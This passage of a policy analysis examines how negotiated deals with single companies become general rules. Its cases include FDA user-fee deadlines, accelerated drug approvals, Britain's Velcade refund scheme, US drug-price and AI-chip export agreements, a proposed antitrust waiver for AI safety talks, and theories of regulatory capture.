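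Conditions on neutrality and diversity can spread by the same means, so later applicants' acceptance of a term is poor evidence of its merit. A better test is whether the deal creates or worsens the problem the condition addresses. Owning NBCUniversal gave Comcast a new reason to favour its own programmes over those of online competitors, and OpenAI's restructuring could have let investors' interests override its safety mission. Buying Frontier's cables, by contrast, gave Verizon no new reason to discriminate in hiring.

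A court could apply such a test, but such cases rarely reach court. A company that has just won approval has little reason to challenge the terms, and an outsider who sues must first show that the decision harmed them.

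## How negotiated drug reviews and early approvals became standard practice

Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For decades, drug companies have negotiated with the agency as a group over how long reviews should take, and individually over how much evidence an approval requires. Both kinds of negotiation produced terms that now apply to companies that took no part in them.

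### The bargain of 1992

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and twelve months for the rest, with the twelve months cut to ten after 1997. The agency can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug.

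A statute authorises the fees for five years at a time, but the deadlines are in a separate goals letter, which officials negotiate with the industry before each renewal. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but Carpenter and colleagues note that missing them could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. Congress votes on the statute after the negotiators have prepared a text. In 2022 it received the goals letter with proposed statutory language and a marked-up copy of the existing law, as a letter in the Congressional Record (2022) shows.

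Officials negotiated this deal with a whole industry, unlike the drug price agreements they have since negotiated company by company. It is still relevant to how agreements become lasting rules, because every applicant, including companies founded long after 1992, faces the timetable that the trade associations negotiated. Congress has renewed the arrangement six times, and each renewal made it harder to abandon. By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. If Congress let the fees expire, the agency would need other money for its reviewers or have to manage with fewer of them.

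FDA reviews became much faster. The Chamber credits the act and puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. It is a business lobby with an interest in the renewal, but few people dispute that reviews sped up. It is harder to say how much the deadlines contributed, because the act also paid for more staff, and a larger agency might have achieved some of the same improvement without deadlines.

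The FDA also made more promises over time. Its goals letter for 2023 to 2027 was 71 pages long, which Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* called "goal inflation".

### The renewal due in 2027

FDA's current authority to collect fees expires at the end of September 2027. The agency's page on the renewal, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer advocates and other outsiders. The count of 57 includes each specialist subgroup's sessions separately, which exaggerates the difference, but only the industry sessions were negotiations.

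BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes an example of the bargaining. The FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in people overseas. The industry appears to have persuaded it to instead cut fees by about $2 million for companies that run those first tests in the United States.

In April 2026 officials presented the nearly finished agreement to outside groups. According to the FDA's meeting summary (2026), some participants worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety. They also complained that the agreement did not measure whether the fees were producing faster, safer drugs, and that independent researchers could not attend new meetings between the FDA and industry on the agency's drug safety monitoring system. The FDA answered that the changes mainly refined existing practice.

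Negotiations ended in May, and the FDA published the proposed letter on 14 August. The letter preserves existing review timelines, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a statement from MichBio, a trade group that supports it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings where a company and the FDA can discuss problems at a factory, and a possible three-month extension to resolve them. Several pilot schemes would become routine. One lets a limited number of companies discuss computer modelling of their drugs with the agency, and such discussions would become part of its ordinary meetings by the end of fiscal 2030.

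Periodic renewal can also shrink an agreement. In *Watchdog Wednesday*, Hobbs (2026) described the proposed deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor, with less hiring. Congress still has to pass a new statute, but in November a senior FDA official said the midterm results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

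### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline miss safety problems. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

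The FDA could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter acknowledged errors, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but said that the agency's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News reports both sets of figures:

| Version | Safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Safety problems among other drugs |
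|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio to three, from almost five. It also shows how few drugs the result depends on, since the percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of those 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been 11 and 7 per cent.

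The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently. An FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but only 28 per cent of the drugs in the corrected figures fell into that group.

In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues first examined whether the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Older applications showed no such bunching. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month before the deadline changed and in the tenth month afterward. It is hard to see what else would have moved the peak.

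In a safety analysis of 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If other drugs have a 5 per cent chance of a warning, their odds are 5 to 95, and odds 3.27 times as high mean a chance of about 15 per cent. Withdrawals are rare, so the ratio for them is based on fewer cases.

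Drugs approved near a deadline might have been riskier from the start if, for example, reviewers needed the full time to resolve doubts about them. The study adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but could not rule this out. Records of advisory committees, the FDA's panels of outside experts, suggested another explanation. Near a deadline, reviewers may have too little time to settle the warnings on a label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

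Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear data errors and omitted obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found the link with safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but the earlier correction is a reason to take their complaint about the data seriously.

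The best later evidence linking rushed reviews to harm comes from deadlines that nobody negotiated. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, particularly when the approvals were most rushed. This makes the general link between haste and harm more believable, because there is no obvious reason why riskier drugs would reach the end of their review in December. It also suggests that regulators would still rush some decisions without user-fee deadlines.

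There is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but weaker evidence that they made drugs less safe. Even if the deadlines did reduce safety, the policy could still have helped patients overall, as Carpenter and colleagues accept, because people with serious diseases received useful drugs sooner.

The deadlines also gave the agency an incentive to rush reviews, which its negotiators could have foreseen. Review times are easy to measure, while harm from a hasty decision may take years to emerge and is difficult to trace to the review. The FDA reports that it met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals in fiscal 2025, but patients would learn more from a goal that measured how approved drugs performed. The 30-day limit on federal reviews of AI models could create similar pressure, although no fees depend on it.

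### From HIV drugs to a general route

While the industry was negotiating over speed, patients were demanding earlier access to unproven treatments. In the late 1980s, people with HIV were dying while researchers waited for drug trials to show an effect on survival. Activists, including the group ACT UP, pressed the FDA to accept earlier signs that a drug worked.

Those signs are surrogate endpoints, laboratory or other measurements used in place of a benefit patients would notice, such as living longer. The FDA approved the HIV drug didanosine in October 1991 largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Relying on a surrogate saves time but can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A trial then found that patients taking two of the drugs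 died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

In December 1992 the FDA turned its approach to HIV drugs into a regulation on accelerated approval. It covered drugs for any serious or life-threatening illness that offered a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company had to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, then complete a confirmatory trial to establish whether the benefit was real. If the trial failed, or the company did not carry it out properly, the FDA could withdraw the approval.

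An exception for a few products hardened into a regulation within about a year. Congress put a version of this accelerated route into law in 1997 and rewrote it in 2012. The 2012 law told the FDA to consider how severe and rare a disease was and whether patients had alternatives. It also renewed the user fees, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026). Since 1992, more than one in ten new drug approvals have used the accelerated route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

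How often later trials confirm the benefit depends on what counts as confirmation. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years:

- The FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval.
- Companies had withdrawn 10 (22 per cent).
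- Seven (15 per cent) remained unresolved.

However, only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) had been shown in confirmatory trials to help patients live longer or better. The other conversions relied on measures such as how long a tumour took to grow, which is often itself a surrogate. A company can therefore satisfy the FDA without ever showing the benefit that the first surrogate was supposed to predict.

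### Eteplirsen and the next muscle drugs

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal disease, mainly affecting boys, in which the muscles make almost none of the protein dystrophin. In 2016 the company Sarepta sought accelerated approval for eteplirsen, a drug that can help some patients make a little dystrophin. The main trial had only 12 participants. The FDA's reviewers recommended rejection, and its advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence on dystrophin was inadequate. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled the reviewers and approved the drug.

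According to the FDA's published record of the dispute, Woodcock had also argued internally that Sarepta needed capital to continue developing similar drugs. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) object to such reasoning in general, arguing that the FDA, at least as now constituted, should not give separate weight to innovation when it judges a drug. When an approval depends on a company's finances, evidence about an investment can take the place of evidence that the treatment works.

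Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, appealed against the approval and warned that it would lower the standard for other drugs. The next three drugs of the same type allow a partial test of this prediction. The table gives average dystrophin, as a percentage of the normal level, from each drug's label:

| Drug | Accelerated approval | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen | 2016 | 0.16% | 0.44% |
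| Golodirsen | 2019 | 0.10% | 1.02% |
| Viltolarsen | 2020 | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Casimersen | 2021 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Unger was right that the eteplirsen decision would matter beyond one product. It set a practical precedent, because the FDA accepted dystrophin as a surrogate in all three later cases, including viltolarsen, which came from a different company. But each later drug raised dystrophin by more than eteplirsen had, so the FDA did not keep accepting smaller effects. It also rejected golodirsen at first because of safety risks, then approved it four months later after Sarepta appealed.

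None of these approvals established how much dystrophin a patient needs to stay stronger for longer. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that the confirmatory trial of golodirsen and casimersen had missed its main goal. The FDA had approved golodirsen almost six years earlier and casimersen more than four years earlier.

### Aducanumab and the next Alzheimer's drugs

In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis found a small benefit in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers declined to accept the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

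The FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021, because aducanumab reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in patients' brains. The agency had not asked the committee whether plaque reduction was an acceptable surrogate. Doctors for America, a physicians' advocacy group, told Congress that the surrogate was unvalidated and that advisers had raised significant safety concerns.

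The FDA used the same surrogate, plaque reduction, in January 2023 to grant accelerated approval to lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug. But a large trial had already found that lecanemab modestly slowed patients' decline, and the drug received full approval that July. That same January, the agency refused accelerated approval to a third drug, donanemab, because too few patients had taken it for at least a year. It approved donanemab in 2024 on evidence from a larger trial. The aducanumab decision may have made plaque reduction easier to use as a surrogate, but the next companies still had to produce better evidence.

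Insurers and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid usually consider the FDA's evaluations when they decide what to cover, and doctors rely on them when prescribing, as Ramachandran (2025) told the Senate. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, departed from this pattern in 2022 when it restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in approved trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial, so the trial will not establish whether the FDA was right to approve it.

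These cases suggest that a contested decision can settle which surrogate the FDA will accept for similar drugs, but they are poor evidence that either decision lowered the standard for medicines generally. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Zhang et al., 2020) found that at least two pivotal trials (the main studies behind an application) supported 81 per cent of approvals in 1995 to 1997, 60 per cent in 2005 to 2007 and 53 per cent in 2015 to 2017. Most of that decline came before the FDA approved eteplirsen. The decline may partly reflect a growing number of drugs for rare diseases, for which two large trials are often impractical.

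### What Congress repaired in 2022

From the start, accelerated approval gave companies less reason to finish testing a drug, because they could already sell it and a failed trial could take it off the market. Patients also had less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the treatment. The risk also exists outside accelerated approval. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, a study of new drugs from 2020, concludes that when the FDA accepts less evidence, studies are typically deferred until after approval, and that it is unclear how far the agency can ensure they are completed on time.

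Withdrawing a drug could take the FDA years. In 2011, the agency granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births. In 2019, a confirmatory trial showed no benefit, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and obtained a hearing. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress made four main changes:

1. The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug.
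2. It must set the conditions for the trial, such as target dates, by the time of approval.
3. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and failing to pursue a trial diligently breaks the law.
4. A faster withdrawal procedure replaces the old hearing process.

The first change probably matters most. A company that has enrolled most of its trial patients before approval has less opportunity to delay, and the trial is less likely to lose participants to the marketed drug. But Congress left the decision to the FDA and did not change the requirement that a surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The law can produce answers sooner about a drug like eteplirsen, but it does not prevent the FDA from approving such a drug.

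These repairs took thirty years for several reasons. Early HIV drugs gave the route a good reputation, and later trials showed that some of its surrogates worked. Companies wanted to keep their products on the market, and many patient groups feared losing access to treatments. The cost of an ineffective drug was spread across insurers, taxpayers and patients who might never know that it had not helped them. Aducanumab made that cost much easier to see because Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for a drug that could have been given to millions of people. In September 2022, the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, about a third of them past their planned completion dates.

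Reformers also needed to attach their changes to a bill that Congress was likely to pass. In June 2022 the House included changes to accelerated approval in its bill to renew the user fees. In September, with the fees about to expire, Congress passed a version without those changes, then enacted them in a spending law three months later. The fee deadline gave reformers an opportunity to propose the changes, but legislators also had a reason to drop them when time ran short.

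## How relief granted to one company becomes a standing programme

Some governments have also bargained with drug makers over paying for approved drugs. In one kind of bargain, a government lifts a restriction or tariff for one company, or agrees to buy a product it had previously refused to buy. In return, the company gives up money, lowers a price or supplies data. Competitors then want the same relief. If officials respond by publishing terms on which anyone can apply, the exchange becomes a standing programme.

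### The refund for Velcade

In England and Wales, an official body called NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether treatments are worth their price. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY equals a year in full health or a longer time in poorer health. In 2007 NICE's usual limit was about £30,000 per QALY.

Velcade treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In October 2006 NICE initially recommended against it, although patients taking it lived about six months longer on average than those on the standard treatment, according to *Innovation in Oncology Drug Development*. The manufacturer, Janssen-Cilag, offered to refund the NHS for patients whom the drug did not help.

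Doctors would judge each patient's response to Velcade by M-protein, a substance in the blood they already measured in myeloma patients. Each patient would receive up to four three-week cycles of the drug. If the M-protein level fell far enough, the NHS would keep paying. Otherwise the company would refund the cost of the drug, about £12,200 for four cycles. In NICE's *Summary of VELCADE® Response Scheme*, the company expected to refund at least 15 per cent of NHS spending on the drug and estimated that the scheme would cut the cost per QALY from £33,500 to £30,800.

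Janssen-Cilag proposed that treatment should continue if a patient's M-protein fell by at least 25 per cent, and the health department supported this. When NICE tried to change the terms, the company objected that patients with a "significant clinical outcome" would lose access, according to NICE's record of the consultation. The final guidance set the threshold at 50 per cent. NICE (2007) called the result a "win-win solution", but if a patient's M-protein fell by 35 per cent, the NHS would now get its money back and the patient would have to stop treatment.

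A refund also left Velcade's official price unchanged. Some other countries consider British prices when they set their own, so a visible cut could have cost the company money abroad.

### How Britain made such schemes routine

Britain had a scheme of this kind before Velcade's. In 2002 NICE rejected several drugs for multiple sclerosis as too expensive. After strong opposition, the health department agreed to fund them while researchers followed patients to see whether the drugs were worth their price. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* describes the arrangement.

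But Velcade showed other companies how they might reverse a rejection without openly cutting their prices. *The Cost-Sharing Solution*, an article in the trade journal RPM Report, described Velcade and another myeloma drug, lenalidomide, as precedents and predicted more deals. The NHS paid for the first 26 cycles of lenalidomide, or about two years, and the manufacturer paid for any after that. According to *Risk sharing arrangements for pharmaceuticals*, the NHS paid for 14 injections of the eye drug ranibizumab and Novartis covered the rest. These companies copied the idea of sharing the cost but used different terms from Velcade's.

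In 2009 the health department and the drug industry agreed a new version of their national agreement on drug prices, which made such arrangements routine and called them patient access schemes. Companies could submit proposals to a special unit, which reviewed them before NICE considered them. This procedure was itself negotiated, so Britain moved from deals with single companies to a deal with the industry without first passing a statute on the schemes.

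Simple discounts then became the most common type of scheme, according to *How can we improve patients' access to new drugs under uncertainties?* This may be partly because they need less work. A discount can simply appear on the invoice, whereas Velcade's scheme required hospitals to sign a contract, check each patient's results and claim refunds. Janssen-Cilag had predicted that the scheme would add no administrative cost for the NHS, which seems optimistic.

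Discounts also made the NHS less likely to learn from each purchase. Velcade's refunds depended on how patients responded, and Janssen-Cilag had offered to collect national data on this. A hospital buying a drug at a fixed discount pays the same whether or not the drug works.

How much money the schemes saved is less clear. The 15 per cent figure for Velcade was a forecast. In 2012, NICE's *Review of TA129; Bortezomib monotherapy for relapsed multiple myeloma and TA171* covered Velcade (bortezomib) and lenalidomide. Lenalidomide's scheme was then almost three years old, but the drug's manufacturer said an accurate analysis of savings could take another two or three years. The review still proposed leaving the guidance on both drugs in place unless significant new information appeared. A scheme meant to deal with uncertainty about a drug's value could therefore become permanent before anyone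 had measured how much it saved.

Outsiders usually cannot do the calculation because most of the discounts are confidential. Janssen-Cilag offered to share its refund totals with the health department but not with the public.

Critics complained that companies used such schemes to pressure NICE into recommending their drugs, according to In Vivo Blog (2009), a trade publication. The Velcade case only partly supports this complaint. The company got its drug into the NHS without cutting the list price, but on stricter terms than it had offered.

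### Price agreements with US drug makers

On 31 July 2025 President Trump wrote to leading drug makers asking them to match the lowest prices in other developed countries, which his administration calls most-favoured-nation prices. Pfizer reached the first agreement on 30 September. Its main terms appear in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces First Deal to Bring Most-Favored-Nation Pricing* (2025) and in news reports:

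- Pfizer would offer these prices to every state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes.
- It would also charge them for its new medicines.
- In return, it would get a three-year reprieve from planned tariffs on drugs, on condition that it invested in US manufacturing.

The tariff had not taken effect because Trump had yet to issue the necessary proclamation, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *The Trump Administration Continues to Make Drug Pricing Moves*. Pfizer was making concessions to avoid a threatened tariff, much like a polluter who accepts a voluntary agreement to avoid a law. By December, Trump had announced 14 such deals, according to The White House (2025).

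Neither Pfizer nor the government published their contract. PhilSTAR Life's *Trump announces Pfizer deal he says will lower certain drug prices* (2025), an AFP story, reports that Trump gave few details about which drugs the deal covered, or how many. This makes it difficult to estimate the savings, especially because Medicaid already receives large rebates. Suppose a drug has a list price of $100 and Medicaid pays $40 after rebates. The agreement saves Medicaid nothing if the lowest foreign price is $45, but $10 if it is $30. The true foreign price may also be secret, as it often is in Britain.

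Some companies that made price agreements also got faster drug reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, under which it aims to decide on a drug within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. These are separate from the priority review vouchers that Congress created in 2007, which companies can sell. The FDA later made affordability one of the criteria for the new vouchers. On 16 October it announced a voucher for a fertility drug from EMD Serono, and the White House announced a price agreement with the company the same day. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk also received vouchers for weight-loss drugs in November as they agreed to lower prices.

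The timing suggests that the vouchers were part of the bargaining, although the companies might have qualified without the price cuts. Unlike accelerated approval, a voucher does not change the evidence a drug needs, but it gives reviewers much less time to examine that evidence, even though a drug's price has no bearing on how long the review should take.

Federal agencies soon began turning the agreements into broader policy. In November 2025 the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid announced a voluntary programme through which drug makers could offer Medicaid prices based on those abroad. It is the closest American equivalent to Britain's 2009 procedure, since companies could apply without a meeting at the White House. In December the agency proposed compulsory trials of a similar approach in Medicare, and in January 2026 Trump asked Congress to write the price agreements into law. None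 of these steps by itself required companies without an agreement to match foreign prices, which would take a final regulation or a statute.

The US policy also affected Britain, which agreed in December 2025 to pay 25 per cent more for new medicines. NICE's usual limit was to rise to £35,000 per QALY, so Velcade, at £33,500, would have fallen within it without any refund.

### The 15 per cent arrangement for AI chips

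Nvidia and AMD sell the processors that AI developers use to train and run their models, so their agreements with the government concern who may buy hardware, not how developers test or release models.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then negotiated with Trump. According to the Tax Policy Center, Trump said in August that he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue in return for approval. They settled on 15 per cent. AMD received similar terms for its MI308 chip.

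The payment had little formal basis. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. Members of Congress also expected others to follow it, but called it a "dangerous precedent" in a letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

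The deal earned the government very little. One Wall Street firm had estimated that it would receive about $2 billion. But Nvidia reported in its February 2026 annual report that H20 sales under the new licences were about $60 million, so a full 15 per cent would have been $9 million.

### How a private bargain became a rule and a tariff

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. This time officials published the terms, in two documents issued a day apart.

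| | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | H20 and MI308 | H200, MI325X and others within set performance limits |
| Payment | 15% of revenue from sales to China | 25% tariff on chips entering the United States |
| Basis | Licences for each company, but no regulation on payment | An export rule and a presidential proclamation |
| Who could apply | Nvidia and AMD | Any company whose chips qualified |

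The export rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials previously refused licences for such chips by default. Under the rule, they consider each application individually if the exporter meets several conditions. The exporter must show that its exports will not delay orders from US customers, and its shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half its shipments to the United States. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export. The rule does not mention a payment.

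The White House's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes the payment, a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips. It exempts chips for most domestic uses, including US data centres and research. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China are not exempt, and the export rule requires them to pass through the United States for testing. An importer would owe $7,500 on a chip that customs officials valued at $30,000. Companies can often reclaim tariffs on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules that out for these chips.

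Selling access to the Chinese market went from a bargain with two companies to published terms in about five months. The new terms also addressed concerns that the August payment had not, such as shortages for American buyers. But the export rule took effect immediately, without public comment, so competitors and customers had no formal chance to challenge its wording beforehand.

### Whether the government may charge for exports

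The US Constitution prohibits any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving US ports, even though Congress had approved it as a user fee, as the Washington Examiner notes in *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* A user fee can be lawful, but it has to reflect the cost of a government service, and a percentage of a chip's value does not.

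The government's best defence is that it collects the money on imports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. In principle the tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and a chip made in America and sent to China would avoid it. A court could therefore treat it as an ordinary tariff.

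Opponents reply that the chips come to America only because the export rule requires it. Dong (2026), who works for a legal advocacy group, argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the charge is in substance a tax on exports. Dong adds that the new route may have weakened the government's position. Officials could argue that nobody was exporting the H20s from a US state, because those chips could travel directly from Taiwan to China, but the H200s leave from the United States.

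There are two further objections. Export control law states that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application. The tariff law lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, but this tariff seems designed to raise money from chips that are only passing through. Both objections are persuasive, since Trump described the payment as the price of approval. However, the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees, and courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude over tariffs.

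It is also unclear who would sue. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to challenge a payment if winning could cost them their licences. Dong suggests that competitors, cloud companies and American chip buyers could claim that the exports harmed them. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court over the arrangement in January 2026, but they asked for company records and did not ask the judge to cancel it.

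Congress could settle the questions about the two statutes by amending them. One bill would prohibit most such exports unless Congress approved each licence. But no ordinary law could authorise the payments if they violate the Constitution.

### A programme that China could stop

General terms did not guarantee sales. By February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for small quantities of the H200 but had earned no revenue from it, and in July a senior official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October.

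In November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China but gave no reason. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. US policy may also have been tightening. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes new US rules, issued the day before the announcement, that bar advanced chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers.

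Velcade's manufacturer needed agreement only from NICE and the health department, and the NHS was the buyer. The chip programme also depended on the Chinese government, which withheld approval for large-scale imports even after the US government licensed sales. Officials can turn a deal into a general rule quickly, but companies may still stop using it.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a different kind of relief, a narrow waiver from US antitrust law for talks about safety. The law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products or raise prices, so a joint decision by AI developers to slow down could be illegal. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

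The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Chatbot subscribers filed the suit on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, because executives can reach the same opinion independently. But the case shows why a company might want protection before its staff meet a competitor's staff.

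In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the antitrust experts asked about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can use guidance to judge when the agencies are likely to object, but it does not bind courts or private parties, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. An exemption written into law could block such suits.

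An exemption's wider protection is also its main risk. If two labs share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, their customers probably lose nothing, and the law may already allow it. An agreement to delay a model deprives customers of a product, even if the delay is justified on safety grounds. A broad exemption could protect both agreements, along with a delay intended mainly to protect profits. Guidance could distinguish between these cases, would be available to developers that had never asked for relief, and would be easier to revise than an exemption.

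US officials have taken this route before. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for sharing cybersecurity information. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission issued general guidance based on the same reasoning. In 2015, after officials had 15 years of experience with the narrower approach, Congress created a limited antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

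## How to tell useful learning from capture

When a general rule resembles a company's earlier agreement, officials may have learned from the agreement what works. The company may also have used the agreement to get a rule that suits it at the public's expense. The text of the rule can look the same either way, so distinguishing learning from capture requires evidence about how the rule was made and what effects it had.

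### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his theory, an industry can seek four things from the state: money, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and control of prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more to the industry than money, because a subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it.

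Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so railways had most reason to want strict limits where their average haul was short. As predicted, limits for four-wheel trucks were about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul. Limits were also higher in states with more farm trucks and better roads, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation between states.

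The result for roads doesn't show which theory is right, because a legislature that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on stronger roads. Stigler had more direct evidence from Texas and Louisiana, which set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. That difference is hard to explain except as a way to protect the railways.

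Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out, but later scholars built much of the idea on it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to one of its habits in particular, which is to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Almost every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They want a charge of capture to establish three things:

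1. A definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the old US airline regulator, which kept new airlines out for decades, probably comes closest, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the public interest be defined by statutes Congress has passed. That gives investigators a fixed point of comparison, but it is less helpful for AI agreements, many of which exist because no statute covers the subject.

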